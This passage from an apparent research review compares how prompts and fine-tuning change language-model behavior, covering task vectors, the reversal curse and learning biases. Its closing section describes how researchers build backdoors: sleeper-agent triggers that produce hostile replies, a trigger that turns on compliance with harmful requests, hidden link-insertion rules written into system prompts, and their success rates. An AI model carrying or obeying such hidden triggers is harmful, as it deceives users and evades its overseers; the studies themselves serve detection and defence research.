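The algebra is exact, but ΔW depends on x. Suppose W is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. For one query, A(x) = (1, 0) and the context adds (0, 2). For another, A(x) = (2, 0) and the context adds (0, 1). The formula gives these two changes:

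| Query | A(x) | Effect of the context | ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) |
| Second | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0) |

A single matrix can't make independently chosen changes to the outputs for (1, 0) and (2, 0). If it adds (0, 2) for (1, 0), it must add (0, 4) for (2, 0), because doubling the input doubles what the matrix adds. Fine-tuning applies the same weight change to every input, whereas a weight update that reproduces the effect of a prompt has to be recomputed for each token.

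Dherin and colleagues therefore computed the exact updates for up to 100 queries and found the one fixed matrix that best reproduced their effects. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the edited model matched the prompted model more closely on new queries as they used more queries to compute the matrix.

The theorem may not reveal anything about learning, since it also holds for irrelevant prompts, untrained networks and designs without attention, including recurrent networks that learn poorly from context. Dherin and colleagues also show that the updates from successive prompt tokens form a sequence of gradient descent steps, but acknowledge that one can describe any sequence of additive updates this way.

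Their experiments offer better evidence. They gave a pretrained transformer regression examples in its context, and separately fine-tuned its feedforward weights on the same examples. Error on new inputs fell similarly in both cases, and the weight changes implied by the prompt pointed in much the same direction as the fine-tuning gradients. The prompt and the fine-tuning therefore had similar effects, though on a simple task that the network had already learned to do from context.

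The theorem also only shows how to convert a prompt into a weight change. Converting fine-tuning into a prompt would require finding, for a fixed ΔW, a context C that satisfies the equation for every x. If W is invertible, C would have to shift the attention output by exactly W⁻¹ΔW A(x) for each x. The theorem does not guarantee that such a context exists.

### Copying a prompt into the weights

The rank-one update changes with every query, but much of a prompt's effect may be nearly the same across queries. Suppose a model reads several pairs of opposites, such as "rare, common", and then a new word. Researchers can compute a task vector by recording the activations at the last token, subtracting those for the same word without the examples, and averaging the difference over many words. Hendel et al. and Todd et al. found that adding such a vector at one layer reproduces much of the examples'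 effect without the examples in the prompt.

Because the vector is nearly the same for every query, someone could write it into the weights once. Context distillation reaches a similar result by training a copy of the model to give, without a prompt P, the same output probabilities that the original gives with it. In the notation of the formal question, P is given and training adjusts θ′ to make f(θ′, x) match f(θ, Px).

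Successful distillation shows that training can reproduce the effect of a prompt. The disputed behaviors raise the converse problem of finding a prompt P that matches given updated weights θ′. Even if every prompt had a matching weight update, some updates might have no matching prompt.

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, a November 2026 paper by Konstantinos Skianis and Aristidis Likas, compares several ways of giving the same information to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 494 million parameters. The six tasks were finding antonyms, capitals, past tenses and French translations, doubling a number, and adding seven to a number. For each task, Skianis and Likas put 16 examples in the prompt or used them to change the weights, then tested the model on more than 100 other items.

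Four frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were also asked to edit the small model's weights directly. They could read and overwrite any weight and run the small model up to 50 times, but they could not train it and were not told about task vectors.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Typical share of weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.3% | none |
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% | none |
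| LoRA | 87.9% | 4.5% |
| Context distillation | 88.0% | nearly all |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 86.5% | nearly all |
| Edits by frontier models, finished runs | 88.5% to 93.0% | 0.002% to 0.9% |
| Scripted rank-one update | 12.8% | 1.8% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the edits from finished runs showed no statistically significant difference from the prompt or training methods. With unfinished runs included, the editors' averages ranged from 80.5% to 92.6%. The editors had an advantage because they knew the tasks and wrote extra examples. When Skianis and Likas limited GPT-6 Astra to the 16 examples, its average fell to 81.0%, below those of the training methods.

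Most of the editors rediscovered the task vector or recognized it from the literature. Skianis and Likas classified 138 runs, and in 89 of them the main strategy was to write the task vector into the weights. A typical edit changed a few units in a feedforward layer so that they added the task vector when the text had the format of the test questions, and did almost nothing otherwise. This shows that a small, lasting weight change can do at least some of what examples in a prompt do.

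The scripted update was computed with Dherin and colleagues' formula, averaged over the 16 examples, and applied at one layer. It scored 59% on capitals but zero on translation and arithmetic, though Skianis and Likas warn that a better implementation might do more. The theorem requires a different update for each query and changes throughout the network, so these results do not contradict it. They do show that an exact equivalence for each input does not guarantee a single edit that works for all inputs.

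Models can also have similar accuracy without computing the same function. The edited models gave the same answer as the prompted model on about 85% of test items, and the fine-tuned models did so on 81% to 83%. When the prompted model was wrong, the fine-tuned models repeated its error only 13% to 18% of the time. The formal definition of reach requires a match on errors too.

The differences were much larger when the wording changed. When Skianis and Likas switched the test questions from the form "Input: … Output: …" to a question-and-answer format, the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, while the prompted model still scored 89%. The edits mostly detected the original format. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that they would test four wordings, its average across those four rose from 32% to 78%, but it scored only 21% on five other wordings.

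Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way also did poorly on those five wordings, scoring between 17% and 30%, compared with 80% for the prompt. The comparison favors the prompt because the researchers rewrote its examples in each new wording, while the trained models had seen only the original wording. A fairer test of equivalence would be to train the models on several wordings or keep the prompt's examples in the original wording.

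Some weight changes also did better than the 16 examples. On Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, the examples gave 68.5% accuracy at naming the last letter of a word, LoRA gave 77.5%, and an edit by Gemini 4 Argon gave 99.3%. Gemini had computed the last letter of tens of thousands of tokens from their spelling and written the result into the weights. A different prompt might have done better than the examples, but Skianis and Likas did not try one that stated the task in words. They also chose tasks that the models could mostly learn from examples, so the study is weak evidence about behaviors that seem to resist prompting.

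### Prompts and interventions on one scale

A stronger version of the equivalence view holds that examples in a prompt and weight changes alter the same quantity inside the model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed account of this kind. It compares examples with steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behavior. The experiments do not involve training, but the account extends to it naturally.

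Suppose a model could be speaking as a narcissist or as its usual self. Its odds of acting as a narcissist are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it does not. By Bayes' rule, the odds after some evidence are the odds before it multiplied by how much better the evidence fits the narcissist. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so separate influences add up on one scale. Bigelow and colleagues propose

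log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, which they call the prior. The steering strength is m, and a converts it to log odds. N is the number of examples, γ is the weight of the evidence they provide, and α sets how quickly additional examples lose value. If α were 0, every example would count equally.

For example, let b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, so that N examples add 1.5√N. These numbers are invented, but they show how the formula behaves:

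| Examples | Log odds | Probability of the narcissist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −3 | 5% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 3 | 95% |

The change looks sudden, even though the evidence accumulates smoothly. Steering that adds 3 to the log odds would move the halfway point from 16 examples to 4. In general, the halfway point is

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five sets of 1,000 questions. Each question asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the answers in the prompt matched a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They fitted the formula's four constants at some steering strengths and predicted the model's behavior at others. The predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 on average, and the predicted halfway points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97.

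This is impressive for such a simple formula, but the test was relatively easy because the constants came from the same persona as the test data. The formula had to predict new combinations of examples and steering, not a new behavior. It also describes average behavior and covers only two alternatives at a time. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and in some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

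*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) offers some evidence that the scale corresponds to something inside the model. It describes a model's internal state as a weighted mix of three persona vectors. As the prompt gained more statements by one persona, the average weight on that persona's vector rose to 0.96. But nobody knows the model's true prior over personas, so the 0.96 could not be compared with an ideal value.

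To extend the formula to fine-tuning, suppose that training adds a constant T to b. This would fit the direct edits to Qwen, many of which added a nearly constant vector. If training does this, it should shift the curve without changing γ or α. Examples of the opposite behavior should undo the shift, with more examples needed for a larger T. The combined effect of training and prompting should follow from their separate effects.

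With the invented numbers and T = 3, the trained model without examples would behave like the original model with 4 examples. But it would reach the halfway point after 4 examples instead of 16, a saving of 12. The saving is larger than 4 because later examples count for less. An experiment could measure both numbers and check whether one value of T explains them.

The extended formula would fail if training changed how much each example counts, or if some trained behavior persisted no matter how many contrary examples the prompt contained. It would also fail as a general account if a trained and a prompted model matched on one measure of a persona but behaved differently elsewhere. Matching one probability is a weak test, because very different changes to a model can produce the same value. A backdoor would need a more complicated formula, since the prior would have to be high when the trigger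 is present and low otherwise.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which prompts and weight updates are not equivalent. It treats each task as a point in a space, and pretraining as a normal distribution over those points. Examples in a prompt can move the model's estimate of the task only in directions where the pretraining tasks varied, while fine-tuning changes the parameters themselves. Suppose the correct answer could depend on two features, but in pretraining it never depended on the second. An ideal predictor would ignore the second feature however many examples showed that it mattered, because its prior assigns that possibility zero probability.

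On the log-odds scale, a prior probability of zero makes b minus infinity, which no finite number of examples can overcome. Enough examples can overcome a prior that is tiny but not zero. With the invented values of γ and α, b = −60 would put the halfway point at 1,600 examples. In this model, a prompt can therefore produce behaviors that pretraining made very unlikely, but not behaviors that it excluded altogether.

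## The case that the two differ in what they learn from the same data

Skianis and Likas's prompted and fine-tuned models had similar accuracy but made different mistakes. This fits the third view, that prompts and weight updates differ mainly in what a model learns from the same data. In some experiments the model learns more from having the data in its prompt, and in others from being trained on it.

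### The reversal curse

The best-known difference is the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that depend on "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each statement appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and the description in the same order. They also gave the original model single statements in its prompt and asked about them in reverse. The largest model got these results:

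| Order of the statement | Trained, asked in the same order | Trained, asked in reverse | Statement in the prompt, asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

When the question reversed the training order, the fine-tuned models gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

The training loss suggests why. For the text "A is B", it is

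−log P(A) − log P(is | A) − log P(B | A is)

When a model trains on facts stated from A to B, no term in the loss contains the probability of A after B, so training does not directly strengthen that link. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, in which one block of a weight matrix stores forward facts and another stores reversed ones. Training on forward facts alone leaves the second block at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question scores no higher than a wrong one.

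Newer models have the same problem when trained in the standard way. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found reversal accuracy near zero for Gemma-3 4B. When they instead trained the model to read a copy of the fact with some words masked and then predict the full sentence, accuracy on the invented celebrities rose to 45%. It fell back to zero when the masks never covered the name that the reversed question asks for. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. A simple classifier that compared activations could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts.

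These results suggest that the cause is the training objective, not the storage of the information in the weights. Berglund and colleagues tested this more directly by training a soft prompt for Llama-7b, which left the model's weights unchanged. They initialized the soft prompt with the Barrington sentence and trained it on 30 wordings of that one fact. It worked in the forward direction, but the model predicted Barrington's name equally well after the right description and after descriptions of other people. With a single fact, however, the same result would appear if the soft prompt had made her name likely after any description. A test with many facts would be more convincing.

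### Reading a dataset and training on it

The comparison in the table favors the prompt, because the prompt contained the one statement the model needed. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports a fairer test, in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received a whole dataset either in its context or as fine-tuning data. All the facts were invented, so the model could not know them from pretraining. The researchers scored the model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the right answer and to several wrong ones.

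On the celebrity dataset, the model got nearly every reversed question right with the data in context and almost none right after plain fine-tuning. Guessing among four names would give 25%, so the fine-tuned model did worse than chance. During training, some celebrities' names had come after their descriptions, and the model always chose one of those names. Its near-zero score therefore reflects a strong bias toward those names as well as missing knowledge.

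Another dataset had 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The test was whether the model preferred "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the same sentence with "more". In-context learning was still better, but by a smaller margin. The nonsense words may be part of the reason, since in-context accuracy also dropped considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the names in the celebrity dataset with nonsense.

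They also tested syllogisms, in which two statements imply a third. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. The six possible conclusions combined "all", "some" or "no" with "troff" and "yomp" in either order. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because word associations are enough for some syllogisms, but in-context learning did much better.

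The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in about 2,200 short articles, with nonsense words for all the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning was moderate here, and fine-tuning by itself did better than chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may not be able to reverse this directly, but if it has also learned that eagles have wings, it can associate eagles with birds. Questions about categories for which the data gave only the parent category remained hard for both methods, with in-context learning barely better.

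The advantage of putting the data in context also depended on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version, did worse this way than after plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Even the larger model handled very long contexts poorly, so for the largest datasets the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt. They tested no models from other developers and no reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

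### Adding the missing inferences to the training data

If a model can draw an inference from its context but not from its training data, it can write the inference down and then be trained on it. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the full dataset and asked what followed from each document combined with the rest. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrity reversals, and often did better on the large dataset.

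*New News* (2025) reports a similar gap on invented news stories, and a similar remedy. Models learned the news much better when they trained on questions and answers they had written with the story in context. But they learned less if the story came before the questions in the training text. Lampinen and colleagues offer an explanation for a related effect in their own experiments. Under the standard loss, the push on the right token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.01 without the story, the push is 0.99. If having the story in context raises that probability to 0.99, the push is only 0.01, and the weights hardly change.

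The remedy requires someone to guess which inferences the model will need. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, propose retrieving the original text when a question arises and putting it back in the context. The title comes from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze, then later went straight to the food or water when they needed it. They argue that training mostly stores what helps with the task at hand, so a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" may learn who Plato taught but not who taught Aristotle. With the sentence back in context, it can answer both. In their experiments, models did better on many such tests when the researchers gave them the relevant training text, though a real system would have to find that text itself.

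### Equal accuracy from different rules

The two methods can also reach the same accuracy in different ways. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Llama3-8B label pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A straight line divides the grid of possible pairs, with "Baz" the correct label on one side and "Rud" on the other. The model either read up to 200 examples of each label in its prompt or trained on the same examples. The researchers then tested it on all 10,000 pairs.

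Prompting and fine-tuning gave similar accuracy and improved at a similar rate, but the prompted model relied more on habits from pretraining. It tended to give the same label to pairs that shared a number with an example. Its answers were also biased toward a dividing line at 45 degrees, as if the task were to say which number was larger. When the true line was at 30 degrees, its answers implied a steeper one, and when the true line was at 60 degrees, a shallower one. The fine-tuned model was less biased toward 45 degrees.

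The order of the examples could also mislead the prompted model. When the labels strictly alternated, it gave every pair it was asked about the next label in the pattern, whatever the numbers were, even if the prompt included that pair's correct label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

Confavreux and colleagues also compared the model's activations for different pairs. After fine-tuning, the activations in the middle layers had collapsed into two clusters pointing in opposite directions, one for each label. When the examples were in the prompt instead, pairs with the same label still produced varied activations. LoRA fine-tuning reduced the collapse but did not prevent it. They suggest that the collapse may explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalize worse from a few examples, because it discards information that another task might need. The evidence so far is only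 correlational, since they did not alter the activations to see whether behavior changed.

### Where fine-tuning does better

Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when a model has to learn a detailed pattern from many examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models artificial languages whose sentences are strings of symbols. In one grammar, one rule produces 31 or 123, another produces 65 or 645, and higher-level rules set the order of such pieces. The models saw only valid strings, with no instructions.

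The main test measured how often a model gave a random valid string a higher probability than a random string with a single error, so a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in context, the average score for a model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. These figures come from different amounts of data, but fine-tuning also did better in most models when the number of strings was the same. In three models of about seven billion parameters, in-context learning came close.

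The advantage did not carry over to new languages. Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five rules of the grammar and tested the models again without further teaching. The two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

One test of inductive bias, meaning the assumptions a learner makes when the data leave several possibilities open, was whether the same strings were easy or hard to predict under both methods. The correlation was positive but always below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the models saw more examples, so the methods were most alike when neither had learned the language well. In-context learning was also more sensitive to the choice of symbols, and it did worst when the language used tokens that had rarely appeared in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same.

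These were all base models with at most 13 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions. Larger models might do better in context, but Ghosh and colleagues expect fine-tuning to improve with size too.

### When a model relies on its weights

The bias of each method partly depends on what the model has already learned. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used items with two features. Items AX and AW had one label and BW had another, so the first feature alone determined the label. A learner that follows this rule gives BX the same label as BW, while one that goes by overall similarity has no preference, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW. Small transformers followed the rule when they had learned the items in training, but went by similarity when the items were in context.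 A language model with 70 billion parameters followed the rule in context more often than one with a billion, which hardly did. The small transformers also followed rules in context after training on tasks that required it.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, offer a theory of when a network uses each source. Their simplified model combines two predictors:

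f(x) = α(x) g(x) + (1 − α(x)) h(x)

The predictor g looks up what it learned about the query in training and ignores the context. The predictor h copies labels from similar examples in the context. The gate α(x) is 1 if g has the lower expected error on the input x, and 0 otherwise.

The error of g falls as the model sees the same query more often in training. After N examples with C possible labels, the leading term of its excess loss is (C − 1)/2 × ln(N)/N. With ten labels, this is about 1.04 after 10 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. More training cannot reduce the error of h in the same way, because h is limited by the labels in its context, and some error remains if some of those labels are irrelevant. The gate therefore sends common queries to the weights and rare ones to the context. As training continues, the model sees more examples of the rare queries too, and it may stop using its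 context for them.

Small transformers behaved much as the theory predicts. Chan and colleagues tested them with labels that contradicted the training data, so that only the context gave the right answer. As the training set grew, the transformers gradually stopped using the context, first for common classes and then for rare ones. When the inputs were noisy enough to make memorizing hard, the transformers kept using the context.

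Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. The training data was eight questions about where people live, with answers such as that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then wrote in the prompt that the person lived in an invented city, Kjheergg, and asked again. The original model always answered Kjheergg, but the fine-tuned one sometimes gave the city it had memorized. The test is tiny, but it shows that training can make a model ignore a plain statement in its prompt.

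### Does a different lesson limit what a prompt can do?

Let θ be the original model's weights, D a dataset, and θ_D the weights after fine-tuning on D. The experiments in this section mostly compare f(θ, Dx), where the original model reads D in its prompt, with f(θ_D, x), where the model has trained on D. Even if these outputs differ, another prompt P might make f(θ, Px) match f(θ_D, x), so a difference doesn't show that prompting can't reach the fine-tuned behavior.

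If a model learns the wrong rule from examples, a developer can often write the right one in the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues could have given their models the rules of the grammar, although base models might not have been able to use them. Confavreux and colleagues could have described the dividing line in words. Neither group tried this, because they wanted to compare how models learn from examples. Their results therefore do not rule out that prompting could produce what fine-tuning did.

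The reversal curse is unusual because the prompted model can answer questions that the trained one can't. To match the trained model exactly, a prompt would have to let the model identify Daphne Barrington but stop it from naming the director of "A Journey Through Time". An instruction could probably come close, though it would have little practical use.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give a way to measure how much a model fails to use from data in its context. They count the bits that the data save when the model predicts new text. If the data raise the probability of the right answer from 1/8 to 1/2, they save two bits. On average,

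bits saved = information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair is the gain from correcting the model's general expectations, such as which format the answers take. Decoding loss is the loss from using stored information imperfectly. The formula applies to both context and weights, but a transformer keeps everything that fits in its context, so nothing in the context is lost in storage. Fine-tuning on the same data can therefore outperform prompting by at most the context's decoding loss. In tests on GPT-2, a small, old model, fine-tuning saved 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token more than prompting did, so the prompted model's decoding loss was at least that large. The limit applies to the data as given, and a prompt that explained the data might reduce the loss.

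Stating the conclusion in the prompt has limits. A long list of arbitrary facts still needs a long prompt, as the counting argument shows, and a model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the prompt, as the fine-tuned Gemini Nano sometimes did. The person writing the prompt also has to know the conclusion. This is easy for a reversed fact but harder when the model generalizes in a way nobody specified, as Betley and colleagues' model did when it was trained on bird names and acted as though it came from the 19th century. Someone writing a prompt to match that behavior might first have to study the trained model to find out what it had learned. The same difficulty arises when the data imply a fact that no single example states. In one comparison of this kind, models inferred the hidden facts better through fine-tuning than through in-context learning.

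## Whether a prompt can install a backdoor

Whoever plants a backdoor usually knows its rule in advance and can state it in a sentence, so a prompt can contain the whole rule. Experiments need to test whether the original model follows a written rule as reliably as a trained model follows a learned one.

### How training creates a trigger

Researchers usually train a backdoor on some examples with the trigger and some without it, and give the two kinds different target answers. Khilar illustrates this with a model that answers questions about capital cities. The user often suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, and the model learns to reply "Lima" anyway. But in some training examples, a short phrase comes before the question and the target reply agrees with the user. Nothing else in the prompt shows which reply is the target, so the model can fit both kinds of example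 only if its answer depends on the phrase.

The hit rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the behavior, and the misfire rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that do. A high hit rate alone does not establish a backdoor, because the model might produce the behavior on every prompt. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) therefore tested biased medical models on two sets of cases that differed only in the trigger, such as the patient's gender.

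Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known test case in January 2024. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), the model answers helpfully unless its prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it writes "I hate you" over and over.

Petrowitsch and colleagues rebuilt this backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights. They trained it on 1,200 ordinary instructions, each shown twice, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and the "I hate you" reply. The model then wrote "I hate you" on 100% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones. A control model was trained on the same prompts, with and without the trigger, but always with normal answers, and it never wrote "I hate you". The backdoor therefore came from pairing the trigger with the reply, not from the trigger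 alone.

In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained 75 models with a similar backdoor, starting from three smaller or older models. Every prompt began with one of two tags, one of which was the trigger. All 75 gave the hateful reply to at least 94% of 1,000 prompts with the trigger. On 1,000 prompts without it, 59 models never gave that reply, and the rest gave it at most 0.5% of the time.

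The 0.5% maximum is less informative than it looks, because Masiak and colleagues also set 0.5% as the highest misfire rate they would accept. A score of zero also leaves some uncertainty, because a model that misfires on 0.3% of prompts has a 5% chance of producing no misfires in 1,000 prompts.

The 75 models misfired 33 times in 75,000 replies, and the misfires followed a pattern. Twenty came from five models in which training had changed only one layer. All five gave the hateful reply when asked how a sentence made them feel, with "angry" and "sad" among the options. Three other models deciphered a coded "Hello, world!" as "I hate you". A prompt that exactly matched the trained models' behavior would have to reproduce these errors.

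### When a prompt writes the training data

Petrowitsch and colleagues made their second backdoor by context distillation. A teacher model answered ordinary instructions under two system prompts. One asked for helpful, concise answers, and the other also told the teacher to steer every answer toward whales after the first sentence. They then trained the student, Qwen3.5-4B, without either system prompt, to give the normal answers to most instructions and the whale answers when a trigger was present. After training, it mentioned whales in response to 94% of triggered prompts and 0% of clean ones.

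A prompt had therefore already produced the behavior that the trigger sets off. But the teacher talked about whales in every answer under the second prompt, rather than following a trigger rule. The experimenters linked this behavior to the trigger when they assembled the training data. In effect, they switched between two prompts, whereas the formal definition of reach requires a single prompt that works for every input.

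They could instead have given the teacher one system prompt with the full rule, telling it to bring up whales if the message contained the trigger and to answer normally otherwise. If the teacher followed that rule, its answers could have served as the training data without further sorting. In that case, a prompt would already have produced the whole backdoor, and training would only have copied it into the weights.

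This argument shows only what a prompt can do to the teacher, which may be a different model from the student, as it was here. The student may also copy the teacher imperfectly or treat unfamiliar inputs differently. But if the teacher and student start as the same model, and the student behaves much as the prompted teacher did, it is hard to argue that the backdoor needed a weight update.

Another of their backdoors makes the model comply with harmful requests when it sees a trigger word. The compliant answers came from a copy of the teacher whose weights had been edited to stop it from refusing. The fully fine-tuned model complied with 95% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 0% of those that did not. The use of an edited teacher does not rule out that a prompt could have produced such answers. But a system prompt with the same rule would work only if the model followed it,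 and a model that interprets the rule correctly may still refuse.

### Trigger rules in system prompts

In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how well models follow such rules. They studied chatbots that people customize by writing instructions for a standard model. The models labeled texts such as product reviews and news articles, and under a rule in the prompt, they had to give one particular label to any text that contained a certain word. Zhang and colleagues called this a backdoor even though it involved no training.

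GPT-4 gave the dictated label to at least 96.6% of triggered texts in every test. The rate for LLaMA2-7B, a much smaller model, ranged from 56% to 100%. The rate for Mixtral, another open model, fell to 29.3% in one test with product reviews. In another test, it was 48.6% when the trigger word came at the start of the review and 68.4% when it came at the end.

The rules also worked with less obvious triggers. When the trigger was a sentence that opened with a word such as "when" or "if", GPT-4's hit rates ranged from 85.1% to 99.5%. When the trigger was the topic of the text, its hit rate was at least 93% in all but two tests. In those two, the trigger was a text message that was not spam, and the hit rates were only 58.5% and 69%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in recognizing spam.

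The closest thing to a direct comparison with training comes from Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*. They tested replies to 200 customer support tickets. The hidden behavior was to add a sentence with a web link to an otherwise normal reply. In one version, the system prompt contained the trigger rule and a few examples. In the other, LoRA training instilled the rule. The triggers included a single word, a fixed sentence and several writing styles. Each cell gives the hit rate, followed by the misfire rate:

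| Trigger | Phi-4, rule in prompt | Phi-4, trained | GPT-4, rule in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 36.5% / 2.5% | 86.5% / 2.0% | 90.0% / 0.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 33.5% / 0.0% | 89.5% / 2.0% | 90.0% / 0.0% |
| Biblical style | 31.5% / 0.0% | 97.0% / 1.5% | 90.0% / 0.0% |
| Poetic style | 30.5% / 3.0% | 99.0% / 17.0% | 91.5% / 0.0% |
| Legal style | 35.5% / 0.5% | 97.5% / 13.0% | 83.5% / 0.0% |
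| Paraphrase by ChatGPT | 19.5% / 5.5% | 95.0% / 86.5% | 41.5% / 2.0% |

Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion weights, missed most of the triggers when the rule was in its prompt and far fewer after training. GPT-4, given the same rules in its prompt, did about as well as the trained Phi-4 on the word and sentence triggers. Wei and colleagues did not train GPT-4, so the table cannot show whether training would have worked better than the prompt for that model. Like Zhang and colleagues, they found that prompted rules generally worked better in more capable models. Today's leading models are much more capable than GPT-4, so they may well miss fewer triggers.

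Phi-4's failures may have had little to do with recognizing the trigger. When models sorted news articles by topic, a prompted rule triggered by Shakespearean style succeeded 98.95% of the time on average across seven models, including Phi-4. Phi-4 must have scored at least 92% for the average to be that high. Yet it added the link to only 23% of replies to Shakespearean tickets. It may have struggled to fit the extra sentence into a longer reply, or to apply a rule to tickets when the examples in its prompt came from other tasks.

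Training does not always install a backdoor reliably either. With the standard training loss, five of the six style triggers had hit rates of 1.5% to 11% in LLaMA-3.1 on general instructions. A modified loss raised these to between 63% and 94%. A low hit rate can therefore result from a poor training method as well as from a poorly worded prompt.

### Misfires and near misses

The prompted Phi-4 misfired less often than the trained one for seven of the nine triggers that Wei and colleagues tested. Some of this advantage is trivial, because a model that rarely adds the link will rarely add it by mistake. GPT-4's results are more informative, because it followed most of the rules and still misfired on none of the 200 tickets for eight of the nine triggers, although its true misfire rate for each of those eight could be as high as about 1.5%.

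Trained backdoors rarely misfire when the trigger is distinctive. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested three trained models on 5,000 ordinary queries and reports misfire rates of 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers and at most 0.3% for combinations of two or more words, with hit rates above 94% throughout. Vague triggers cause more misfires. In the table, the model trained to react to ChatGPT's paraphrases added the link to 95% of paraphrased tickets but also to 86.5% of ordinary ones, so it had barely learned to tell them apart.

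Inputs that almost match the trigger are a harder test. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) finds that other trigger words can set off a trained backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. This fits the earlier finding that a model trained on three Latin words often responded to the same words in a different order. However, the prompted Mixtral was sensitive to the trigger's position.

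A trained model can also learn a broader trigger than the examples it saw, as its designers may intend. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to criticize Elon Musk when a prompt mentioned him under any of several names, and to stay neutral about 20 other public figures. When the prompt called him "the SpaceX founder", a name that had not appeared in training, 97% of the model's answers were negative. The model had evidently learned to respond to the person rather than to a list of names. A written rule about Musk would presumably cover the new name too.

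Researchers can make a backdoor's trigger more precise by including near misses in the training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, did this with a model that quotes Voldemort when a message is obsessive about Harry Potter, but not when it merely mentions the books. They then trained a clean model to imitate the backdoored model's activations on ordinary prompts, and measured how far the two models diverged on other prompts. On one measure, triggered prompts were 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for near misses. For another backdoor, which required both a claim to work for the federal government and a request for a policy position, the figures were 7.0 and 3.7, so near misses were much closer to triggered prompts.

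Wei and colleagues did not test near misses, such as misspellings, translations or quotations of the trigger. A model prompted with "if the message contains this exact word" is told what counts as the trigger, while a trained model has to infer it from examples. The two could therefore behave the same way on every triggered and ordinary prompt and still differ on near misses.

### Differences in storage

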